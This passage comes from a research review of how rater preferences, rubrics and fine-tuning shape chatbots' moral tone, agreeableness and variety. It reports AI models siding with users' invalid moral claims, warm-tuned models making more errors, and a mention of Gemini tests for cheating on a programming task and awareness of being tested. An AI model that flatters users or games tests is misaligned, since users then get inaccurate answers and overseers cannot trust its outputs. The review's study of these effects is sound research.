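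Models can share an idea and still present it differently. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample of 15 models, only five answered with a list of metaphors instead of a single metaphor. One of the five did so in 86% of its answers, while none of OpenAI's models did. Sun and colleagues (2025), whose work Findeis and colleagues discuss, could often identify which model had written a reply even after another model had translated or rephrased it. Models can therefore score high on similarity and still differ recognisably in style.

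Users can also make the answers less repetitive by rewording the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, including one that told the model to think of the metaphor most models would produce and choose another. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers fell from 48% to about 35%. These shares exclude answers that the labelling model could not assign to an idea. Such answers rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%, so some of the apparent variety may be vagueness. Each model's own answers became more varied, but the differences between models increased by a smaller amount, and by one measure did not increase at all. Asking for originality may therefore make a chatbot less repetitive without making it sound less like its competitors.

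### A human baseline for moral text

To show that different developers' chatbots have an unusually uniform moral tone, a study would need to compare their replies with several people's replies to the same users. No study appears to have made this comparison for moral commentary by chatbots from several developers.

The closest study on this topic is *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026), which compares the morals that people and language models draw from stories. Wu and Piper translated plot summaries of 14 novels into 14 languages and had three people write a moral for each story in each language, 588 morals in all. They told seven models to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country would. For the same story, most models' morals varied less between languages than people's did. For one story, the word "justice" appeared in 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals and 7 of Gemini 2.5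 Flash's. Two of the smaller models varied more than people, but Wu and Piper attribute this to poor quality because those models' morals also resembled human ones less.

The comparison is between one model and many people, and a single person who wrote 14 morals for one story would presumably repeat themselves too. It is still a reasonable way to estimate what happens when many readers consult the same chatbot instead of one another. Wu and Piper had also replaced the roughly 12% of human morals that looked too much like a model's work, which could make people seem more varied than they are. Putting those morals back did not change the main results.

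The larger models seem to produce lessons that many people find acceptable. Morals from GPT-4o and Gemini resembled individual human morals more closely than the human morals resembled each other, and readers generally preferred GPT-4o's morals to the human ones. The models' morals also expressed values more explicitly. For a Korean story, one of GPT-4o's was "Self-sacrifice can bring great love", while one person wrote "Fate always finds you". The size of the difference depended on which model labelled the morals. When GPT-4o labelled them by ten basic values, such as benevolence and security, it found none of the ten in 36% of the human morals and 3% of the models'. When Gemini did the labelling, the figures were 5% and 0.1%.

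These results compare each model with itself, so they do not show whether GPT-4o and Gemini draw the same lesson from a story. Wu and Piper have published their data, which would allow that comparison. Their printed examples for the Korean story hint at some similarity, since the morals from GPT-4o, Gemini and Google's smaller Gemma model all mention sacrifice, but these are only a few morals for one story.

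The posts that van Nuenen collected have about 17 comments each and could provide a human baseline for advice. A researcher could measure how similar different people's comments on the same post are, then do the same for replies from different developers' models. Commenters on one forum probably sound more alike than people in general, and some may have used chatbots to write their comments. Both problems would make the models look less uniform, compared with people in general, than they really are.

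## What human raters are asked for and what they reward

Chatbots from different companies could share a moral tone because the companies' raters have similar tastes or work from similar instructions. To test this, researchers need to know what companies tell raters to reward and which answers the raters choose. Companies seldom publish their rating guides, so outsiders know them mostly from leaks. Raters' choices are easier to study because several large collections of them are public, although companies may train on quite different ones.

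### Leaked instructions from OpenAI

Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes internal guides for the hundreds of contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI. A contractor reads a real user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation, and summarises what the user wanted. The contractor then rates and critiques several possible replies. The ratings run from one to seven, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*.

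One guide describes an excellent reply as helpful, accurate and "clear, natural and appropriately warm" in style. OpenAI also has its contractors steer ChatGPT away from flattery and presenting itself as human. International Business Times adds that they should favour fewer emojis and more restrained, professional language.

The word "appropriately" leaves the hardest decision to the contractor. If a user writes "I've decided to leave my partner", one contractor might think "That takes courage" is suitably warm. Another might rate it lower for flattery, since nobody knows yet whether leaving is a good idea. Their ratings would reflect both OpenAI's standard and their own views about break-ups.

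The contractors are also judging replies written to someone else. They sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which may help them decide how much warmth would suit that person. But they have less reason than the user to resent a reply that criticises the user, so their ratings could favour criticism more than users' own votes do.

The guides contain one company's instructions at one time. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human reviewers, but that doesn't show what it tells them to reward. The leak dates from September 2026, after OpenAI had released most of the models in the studies described so far, so earlier raters may have had different instructions.

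### OpenAI's published rules

OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It dropped most of the detailed guidance on style. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI now wants the manner of a reply to depend on the user's language, culture and personal preferences.

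Under a firmer rule on objectivity, users can ask for a particular point of view, but the model should not adopt one merely because they seem to want to hear it. A chatbot that follows this rule would not praise a break-up just because the user seems to hope for praise.

The Spec also gives some guidance on when to comment on a user's plans. According to passages that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model should consider how users might feel after more thought. For example, someone may later regret sending an angry email. The model can mention this and "help the user reflect", but it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision. It may therefore raise a moral doubt as long as it leaves the choice to the user. This leaves open how often it should do so, and a user who gets this reminder with every email could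 reasonably find it preachy.

In a March 2026 post, OpenAI raised a related concern when explaining why it wants models to follow instructions even when some people might disagree with the result. If models followed only the instructions that OpenAI thought good for society, it wrote, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This argument is about obedience, and it supports restraint in moral commentary only indirectly, because a model can help with a plan and still criticise it.

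Thezvi objects that OpenAI treated some values as matters of style. Its update to the Spec removed sections that told models to love humanity and be curious, as well as a reference to kindness. He contrasts the Spec's rules with Anthropic's constitution, which puts more weight on character and virtue. The two approaches might still produce a similar tone, since a rule against paternalism and a respectful character could both lead a model to avoid lecturing.

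Published rules are weak evidence of how chatbots behave or what raters reward. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

### The manner that voters prefer

Findeis and colleagues examined 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena that users voted on between June and August 2024. For each trait, they calculated a strength score (wins minus losses, as a share of all pairs).

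Voters favoured structured formatting (0.17), longer replies (0.16), factual correctness (0.11), more examples (0.10) and confident statements (0.10). They disfavoured brevity (−0.09), an avoidant tone (−0.07), admissions of uncertainty or limitations (−0.05), refusals (−0.05) and follow-up questions at the end (−0.03).

Because refusals are rare, a score of −0.05 can reflect a strong dislike of them. If one reply refused more than the other in 10% of the pairs, that score means the refusing reply lost three-quarters of those pairs. The voters' dislike of avoidance gives developers a reason to make chatbots answer directly, but it isn't the same as a dislike of moral commentary, since a chatbot can avoid a question without judging anyone or tell the user off while answering fully.

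Ethical considerations are not among the five most favoured or the five most disfavoured traits, so their score must lie between −0.03 and 0.10. Replies differed in ethical comment in only 19% of pairs. Within those pairs, voters could have chosen the reply with more of it anywhere from 42% to 76% of the time, which is too wide a range to show whether they like ethical comment.

Findeis and colleagues compared kinds of rater using MultiPref, a collection in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo each judged the same pairs. The table gives the strength scores for the five traits on which the raters differed most. The expert and non-expert groups each have two scores, from separate sets of ratings.

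| Trait of the reply | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |

All the raters had preferences in the same direction, and GPT-4 Turbo's were at least as strong as people's. Findeis and colleagues suggest that models, and to a lesser extent non-experts, may rely on simpler rules of thumb. But GPT-4 Turbo hardly differed from the non-experts in its preferences on length and brevity.

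GPT-4 Turbo's preference for formal language seems stronger than the non-experts', and careless human ratings cannot fully explain the difference. Random choices weaken every measured preference by the same proportion. If non-experts shared GPT-4 Turbo's preferences but chose at random a quarter of the time, their score for formal language would be about 0.13, as observed. But their score for length would fall to about 0.29, and the observed score was 0.37. GPT-4 Turbo may also judge formality in a similar way to the model that labelled the replies, which would raise its score.

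Ethical comment is not in the table, so the raters' scores for it differed by no more than about 0.06. Replacing human raters with a model may therefore do little to change how much ordinary training data rewards ethical comment, though few prompts in that data invite any.

PRISM, with about 8,000 conversations on controversial topics, is closer to moral commentary. Its raters also preferred longer, more confident and more accurate replies, but they favoured politer and less casual language than Chatbot Arena's voters did. The difference could come from the raters, who were different people, from the topics, since people may want more tact when discussing abortion than when discussing a spreadsheet, or both. The politeness result is also less certain, since the Gemini and Claude judges sometimes disagreed on that trait.

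### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Public votes also give developers a reason to enter a model with an appealing manner. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, and Chatbot Arena was testing an experimental version of it around the same time. Some users noticed that the two behaved differently. Findeis and colleagues took the experimental version's replies, which the Arena team had published, and gave the same prompts to the released version.

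The experimental version scored 0.97 for length, 0.96 for bold and italics, and 0.95 for both enthusiasm and engagement with the user. The enthusiasm score means that the judge found its reply more enthusiastic in at least 95% of pairs. The experimental version also used more personal pronouns (0.94) and less formal language (−0.37). None of the ten models that the team compared with GPT-4o differed from it this much in compliments, politeness or formatting.

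Some of these differences, such as longer replies and a less avoidant tone (−0.07), match what voters had rewarded in 2024. But enthusiasm was not among the voters' five favourite traits, so the experimental version was much more enthusiastic than their choices alone would suggest. The replies do not show why Meta gave it this manner, or whether Meta used training or standing instructions to do so.

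One company can therefore offer two very different tones under nearly the same name. Someone who chose Llama 4 Maverick because the Arena version was chatty would have been surprised by the released version. Researchers who use replies from a public leaderboard need to check that ordinary users get the same version.

### Agreement with users' moral claims

Findeis and colleagues measured manner, but raters may also reward a reply for taking the user's side. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, looked for this in three collections of human choices:

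- Chatbot Arena, where users judge replies to their own prompts.
- HH-RLHF, for which Anthropic asked paid workers to choose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request.
- Community Alignment, in which people from five countries chose one of four replies.

The team sampled up to 50,000 examples from each collection and kept the 41,783 in which the user made a claim. A model judge scored each reply as a strong challenge (0), soft challenge (1), clarifying question (2), neutral reply (3), omission of a relevant concern (4), implied validation (5) or explicit validation (6). The scale measures agreement rather than warmth, so "I can see why you were angry, but that was unfair to her" should get a low score.

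| Collection | Chosen reply agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Gap | More agreeable reply chosen, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak, and note that an earlier study by Cheng's team also found small differences in four datasets. Two other judges found a preference in the same direction in all three collections, so the result probably doesn't depend on the main judge, Gemini 3 Flash.

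The preference looks less negligible in the last column, which is calculated from the published shares. When two replies differed in agreement, raters in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time. The gap is smaller in Chatbot Arena only because more of its pairs were tied.

This is close to the 60% preference for warmth in the worked example near the beginning. Under the same idealised training, with β at 0.1, a model that agrees in half its replies would end up agreeing in about 97%. With Community Alignment's choices, it would reach about 73%. These figures assume that raters were rewarding agreement itself. In many cases the user was right, so the agreeing reply was also more accurate, and a good reward model might learn to reward accuracy instead. But a reward model trained on many correct claims could also learn to reward agreement in general, as Bhattacharjee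 and colleagues warn.

Their judge also sorted the users' claims by topic and validity. A claim was "invalid" if it was refuted and "contested" if it had substantial evidence on both sides or experts disagreed about it. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, for four groups of claims.

| Users' claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
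| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreeable replies is concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. Chatbot Arena's moral and interpersonal claims do not fit this conclusion, because the gap there is larger for invalid claims than for valid factual ones. If ties were as common for these claims as for the whole collection, voters chose the more agreeable reply about 74% of the time when the replies differed.

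This figure is uncertain. The team published results only for groups with more than 100 pairs, and in a group barely above that size, the 23.4-point gap would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The judge also had to decide which moral claims were invalid, and reasonable people may disagree about that. It had a separate category for claims based on faith or values, but a user's claim that his sister deserved an insult might fit either category.

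Who judges the replies may explain part of the difference between the collections. In Chatbot Arena, the person who made the doubtful claim also chooses the winning reply. HH-RLHF's workers only imagined being the user, and Community Alignment's designers wanted to study a range of values. Across the data, the preference for agreement was also stronger when users seemed unreceptive to disagreement. But the collections also differ in their prompts and replies, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of users judging replies to their own claims.

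As stakes rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Training on one of these collections would give a chatbot a different incentive than training on the other, especially in serious moral cases.

### Instructions for automated raters

When a model does the rating, developers can give it a written list of criteria, called a rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether kind-sounding criteria can reward undue agreement. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect, such as empathy and supportiveness, and asked Claude Opus to write the rubrics. Their request did not mention flattery. The rubric for supportiveness still rewarded replies that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony favoured replies that avoid "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

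For each value, the team trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a rubric that favoured the value and another with a rubric that favoured its opposite. They then counted how often each copy failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The average was 39.9% for the rubrics that favoured the values, 36.9% for those that favoured their opposites and 37.9% for a neutral rubric. For all 20 values, the copy trained with the rubric that favoured the value failed more often than its counterpart, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points.

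The average difference of 3 points is small, but it was still growing when training ended at 1,000 steps. It was 0.3 points after 10 steps, 1.1 after 250 and 1.7 after 500. The experiment shows that a rubric can encourage undue agreement without mentioning it, but not how often this happens. When the team picked 20 values at random, favouring a value raised undue agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

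Rewording the rubrics may be a practical remedy. When a rubric defines supportive replies as ones that validate the user's views, raters have to mark down a supportive reply that disagrees. The same reply could score well if the rubric defined support as taking the user's feelings seriously.

In a separate test that involved no training, Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user directly before the prompt. This raised the rate of undue agreement in all 14 models tested, by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the models' rates ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. How often a chatbot sides with the user can therefore depend on what it is told about the user as well as on its training.

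### Choices that raters may not stand by

Training on ratings makes most sense if the ratings reflect people's real preferences, but some raters do not try to report theirs. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes a contractor who had trained models for several companies and either chose replies at random or deliberately picked the worst.

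Such choices weaken a preference without reversing it, unless they are very common. Suppose that careful raters would choose a tactful reply over a preachy one 80% of the time. If 10% of all choices are random and another 10% deliberately go to the reply that the rater likes less, the recorded share is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.71.

The reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model then falls from 1.39 to 0.90. Training would still favour tact, but with less force.

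Raters who secretly use chatbots are a different problem, because their choices are not random. OpenAI bans this, yet one contractor told 404 Media that colleagues use AI "all the time". Their ratings would then reflect the chatbot's biases, such as GPT-4 Turbo's stronger preference for formal language. If raters at several companies consulted the same few chatbots, the companies' reward models would become more alike, even if the raters had little in common.

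Attentive people can also choose a reply they would not endorse later, because a vote cast immediately after reading two replies records their first reaction. Participants in Cheng's experiments preferred approving replies, although these left them less willing to repair a conflict than disapproving ones did. After withdrawing an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o, OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. The Model Spec's passage on angry emails covers the same problem, since what a user wants at first may differ from what they would want after reflection.

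It is harder to show that the later judgement is the real preference. Someone who liked a comforting reply on the evening of a quarrel may prefer a blunt one a week later, when they no longer need comfort. Both judgements could be sincere. Researchers could ask raters to judge the same pairs again after some time, and once more after telling them how the conflict ended. If many choices changed, a developer would have to decide on other grounds which judgements to train on.

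### Preferences that correlations can hide

Findeis and colleagues caution that their scores are correlations, so raters may not have cared about a trait even if they usually chose the replies that had it. Length shows how misleading this can be for moral commentary. Take 100 pairs in which one reply contains more ethical comment, and suppose that this reply is the longer one in 70 of them. If voters don't care about ethical comment but choose the longer reply 60% of the time, the reply with more ethical comment will win

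70 × 0.6 + 30 × 0.4 = 54 times.

Voters would seem to slightly favor ethical comment. If they in fact disliked it enough that such replies won four fewer times, the count would be 50, and voters would seem indifferent. Adjusting for length statistically would help, but replies with ethical comment may also be more cautious or formal, or come from a better model.

An experiment could avoid most of these problems by showing raters two copies of the same reply, one with an added moral remark and the other with a neutral remark of the same length. The moral remarks could praise, criticise or caution the user, on prompts that range from white lies to serious harm. The raters' choices would show whether they reward moral commentary itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any model on the human choices they examined, so their results do not show how much of the raters' preference a chatbot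 would learn. To find out, researchers would have to train copies of one model on ratings that differ only in how they treat such remarks.

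## Training experiments on values, tone and variety

Researchers have studied the effects of training by changing one part of it at a time, or by comparing a model before and after a stage of training. They have examined how warm, polite and varied a model's answers are, and what opinions those answers express on social questions.

### Opinions during supervised fine-tuning

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, asked at which stage of training a model acquires its opinions. They put four base models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, through SFT and then preference training. At regular intervals they asked each model 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, including immigration, abortion, the death penalty and family values. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

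The model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the team averaged these probabilities by topic. If the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.68, the "drift" is 0.38. The labels seem reliable, since two members of the team agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of a sample of 100 answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label for 93% of 25,000.

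The team used two public collections of example answers for SFT. WildChat contains real conversations with ChatGPT, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote from a few human examples. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised its neutral share on immigration by 0.38. Training it on Alpaca instead raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15.

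The change on WildChat came within the first 9% of training. The team saved its first copy of the model at about that point, so the change may have come sooner.

The two datasets differ in the same way as the models trained on them. The team classified 72% of the relevant WildChat examples as neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples as supportive. In a sample of WildChat's neutral examples, 62% were refusals and 38% gave a balanced discussion. Much of the apparent even-handedness of a model trained on WildChat may therefore come from refusing to answer.

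Training on the same examples shifted the opinions of Llama and Qwen models in similar directions, while training one model on different examples shifted its opinions in different directions. This is good evidence that similar SFT data can make two developers' models alike, at least in their opinions.

Fine-tuning a base model on WildChat gives only limited evidence against a role for human feedback, because WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already trained with RLHF. A developer who uses those answers for SFT copies some of the effects of OpenAI's RLHF without collecting any ratings. In an experiment that starts from a base model, the copied habits will look like an effect of SFT, even if they originally came from human raters.

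### Opinions during preference training

After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues compared three methods of preference training:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm of classic RLHF, with a reward model and a penalty for straying from the starting model.
- DPO skips the reward model and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against the starting model.
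- Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) also drops the comparison with the starting model, and only tries to make the chosen answer more probable per token than the rejected one by a set margin.

The researchers used two preference datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, the second of which contains answers rated by a language model. They conclude that preference training causes "minimal to no" drift. The table shows the changes on UltraFeedback in the share of answers that support the topic, stay neutral or oppose it.

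| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Action on climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.05 / −0.05 / +0.01 | +0.11 / −0.10 / 0.00 | +0.20 / −0.18 / −0.01 |
| DPO | +0.07 / −0.13 / +0.06 | +0.02 / −0.12 / +0.10 | +0.01 / −0.10 / +0.10 |
| SimPO | +0.11 / −0.10 / 0.00 | +0.18 / −0.17 / −0.01 | +0.27 / −0.24 / −0.03 |

Some of these changes were larger than "minimal" suggests. With SimPO, about one answer in four on climate change moved from neutral to supportive. On immigration, it lowered the share of neutral answers by 0.17, nearly half the increase that SFT on WildChat had produced in the smaller Llama model. All three methods made the model less neutral on all three topics. PPO and SimPO moved it towards support, while DPO moved it towards opposition on two topics and about equally in both directions on abortion.

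The team attributes the small drifts to the data, because the chosen and rejected answers in most pairs take nearly the same position and differ mainly in length, tone or writing style. This explanation is plausible even though some drift remains, since training can amplify a slight but consistent lean in the choices.

It also limits what the experiment can show about moral commentary. If the pairs differ in tone, preference training could change a model's tone a lot without changing its opinions. The team did not measure tone, so its results are compatible with Lambert's view that preference training gives chatbots their warm manner.

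### Pairs that disagree on purpose

To test whether preference training can change opinions at all, Bhatia and colleagues had a Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one for a given position and one against it. In one version of the data the supporting answer was always marked as preferred, and in the other the opposing answer was. The table shows how far the smaller Llama model, after SFT on WildChat, moved towards the preferred position.

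| Topic and winning position | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Inclusive family values, support | 0.00 | +0.21 | +0.01 |
| Inclusive family values, oppose | +0.04 | +0.20 | +0.01 |

Preference training can overturn what a model learned in supervised fine-tuning. The team argues that direct preference optimization strengthens positions the model already holds and moves it only partway towards others. That fits the results on immigration but not on abortion, where the share of answers opposing it rose by 90 percentage points, so it must have started at 10% or less and ended at 90% or more.

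On inclusive family values, DPO raised the opposing share by 0.20, but it also raised the supporting share by 0.18, and the neutral share fell by 0.38. The model took a side much more often without moving clearly towards either one. Training can evidently change how readily a model comments separately from the verdict it gives, and finished chatbots also differ separately in these two respects.

The team attributes the contrast between the methods to their formulas, in which PPO's penalty limits how far the model changes and SimPO stops adjusting the model once it reaches its margin. But DPO's learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was also 20 times that of the other two methods. The team varied the penalty and the margin but reports no comparison at equal learning rates, so the higher rate may account for some of DPO's greater effect.

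PPO also does not always preserve what models learned in SFT. In models fine-tuned on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54, compared with 0.31 for DPO. The published tables list identical drifts for a Llama and a Qwen model here, probably because of a copying error, so the figure may hold for only one of them.

The tests of β, the weight that ties a model to its starting point, also gave mixed results. With PPO, a smaller β allowed more drift, as the formula for ideal training predicts. With DPO, the team reports that a smaller β led to less drift. Real runs stop before they reach the ideal end point, and a setting that strengthens the eventual effect can also slow training's progress towards it. The steep amplification calculated for warmth therefore indicates the direction in which training pushes a model, but it is a poor predictor of how far a particular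 run will go.

### Gemini with and without the later stages

That experiment used small models that an academic group had trained on public data, but evidence from Google DeepMind supports the same conclusion. In an informal research update, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), Josh Engels and colleagues trained the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with SFT alone, using Gemini's own mix of examples. They then compared these models with the public versions, which also went through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

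The tests covered decisions in dilemmas, awareness of being in a test, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful ones, and cheating on a programming task. The team also had models look for unwanted behaviour in replies to 50,000 real user prompts. In nearly all of these checks, the SFT-only models behaved much like the public ones. The team had not expected this and cautions that other model families, or later versions of Gemini, may differ.

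None of these tests measured praise, warmth or preachiness. The closest measure is refusals, which often imply disapproval, but a model can refuse politely or with a lecture. In this comparison, the later stages added little to what SFT had already done, but they might have had a different effect on a model that had learned from different examples.

Deleting the training examples that show an unwanted habit often works surprisingly badly, according to Google DeepMind's follow-up post, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*. The team examined three traits of SFT-only Gemini that it calls "hereditary", including negative emotion and confusion about dates. If preachiness behaves the same way, removing the example answers that contain a lecture might not stop a model from lecturing.

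### Variety before and after tuning

Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF made a model's outputs less varied than SFT did, and later studies have tried to find where in training the variety is lost. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, compared the base version of Qwen3-14B with the finished chatbot. Each version gave ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Liu grouped answers that shared enough pairs of neighbouring letters, as measured by Jaccard similarity, and counted the groups.

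The base model's ten answers to each question formed 9.26 groups on average, and the chatbot's formed 3.58. The chatbot gave ten matching answers to 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1% for the base model. When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, a tuned model gave ten slightly reworded answers that they pass through the body harmlessly.

The size of the drop depends heavily on the length of the answers, which Liu had capped at 40 tokens. In a test on 50 of the questions, the chatbot's answers formed 3.02 groups on average with that cap and 8.30 with a cap of 200 tokens. Ten answers can form at most ten groups, so with the longer answers the base model could average at most 1.7 more groups than the chatbot. Even so, the chatbot gave ten matching answers to 8% of the questions, while the base model did this for almost none.

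Matching letters is also a crude test of meaning. Liu compared answers by embedding similarity on a larger set of 790 questions. By this measure, the chatbot's ten answers to a question counted as the same for 79% of the questions, against 40% by the letter method. For 322 questions, the chatbot apparently gave the same content in different words.

Alibaba has not released a version of Qwen3-14B with SFT but no preference training, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the drop came from each stage. Liu therefore repeated the count on two other series of models whose developers have published the intermediate versions.

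| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr (from Mistral 7B) | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Tülu 3 (from Llama 3.1 8B) | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.26 | – | 3.58 |

In Zephyr, SFT and DPO each lowered the average by about 0.6 of a group, so the averages don't support Liu's conclusion that DPO causes the collapse and SFT does not. Liu relies instead on the share of questions with ten matching answers, which rose from 0% to 1.5% after SFT and 4% after DPO, or from none to three and then eight of 200 questions. In Tülu 3, variety partly recovered after SFT, though the last training stage also included reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. There is stronger evidence that the loss of variety differs greatly between training recipes, and that both of these recipes cause a much smaller drop than the one in Qwen.

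For moral commentary, an experiment's choice of questions matters most. Factual questions can't be used to measure how much variety a chatbot loses when it comments on a quarrel. Ten identical answers about watermelon seeds are a good result if the answer is right. But there may be several reasonable replies to a user who describes a quarrel, and repeating only one would deprive people of the others.

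Less variety within each model also doesn't imply more agreement between models, since tuning could settle two chatbots on different answers.

### Honesty and kindness about a bad cake

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests social manner more directly. In the experiment, someone who has baked a cake asks another person's opinion of it, and the cake deserves one star out of five. Language models chose what the other person would say from four adjectives and their negations. People who want to be both honest and kind tend to choose an indirect phrase such as "not amazing".

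The team described these choices with a formula that psychologists had developed for human politeness. The probability of a phrase u is proportional to

exp(α × [ω₁ × informativeness(u) + ω₂ × kindness(u) + ω₃ × impression(u)]).

Informativeness is how well a listener could work out the true rating from the phrase. Kindness is how high a rating the listener would infer from it. Impression is how clearly the phrase conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The weights ω set how much each aim counts, and α sets how consistently the speaker picks the phrase that best serves those aims. The team could estimate ω, α and the balance the speaker wants to project from a model's choices across many ratings.

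They then trained two models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) on two preference datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) with two methods (DPO and PPO), for a total of eight combinations. They estimated the weights repeatedly during each run.

Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback, which rewards truthfulness and following instructions, increased the weight on informativeness, while HH-RLHF, which rewards being helpful and harmless, increased the weight on kindness. The starting model mattered more than either dataset. Qwen put more weight on informativeness and less on impression than Llama did, whatever the data or method, and training both on the same preferences did not make their weightings converge.

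If that holds for commercial chatbots, raters with similar tastes would not be enough to give two companies' models the same manner. But the experiment may underestimate the importance of feedback, because each run went through the preference data only once. All the PPO runs also used the same ready-made reward model, trained on parts of both collections, so in those runs the two collections could have different effects only through their prompts and the earlier SFT.

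Murthy and colleagues suggest that the base model and its original training text explain the difference between Qwen and Llama. But Alibaba and Meta had already post-trained the two starting models as assistants, so the difference could come just as easily from that training. This would also reconcile the result with *Value Drifts*, where the examples used in SFT had more effect than the choice of model. In both experiments, brief preference training mostly adjusted what earlier training had established.

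The models answered with a single letter, so the study measures how they weigh honesty against kindness, not their tone. A chatbot that would choose "not amazing" on this test could still add several sentences of encouragement in a written reply.

### Training models to sound warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) deliberately changed models' tone and looked for effects on the substance of their replies. They collected 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style while keeping its content. They used SFT to train five models on the rewritten replies: Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o.

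Under the rewriting instructions in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), replies should sound like "someone's closest and most supportive friend", acknowledge and validate the user's feelings, offer reassurance and use an inclusive "we", but leave every fact unchanged.

Warmth rose sharply after two passes through the data, and human raters also judged the new replies warmer. The warm models made more errors than the original models on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The size of the gap depended on what else the user said.

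| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An expression of emotion | 8.9 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

The range given in the paper's summary, 10 to 30 extra points, is well above these averages. The average effect is still large compared with the original models' error rates of 4% to 35%.

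Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so the team also trained three of the five on "cold" versions of the replies, which were direct, concise and free of emotion. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and, except for the smallest, did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap in error rates from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

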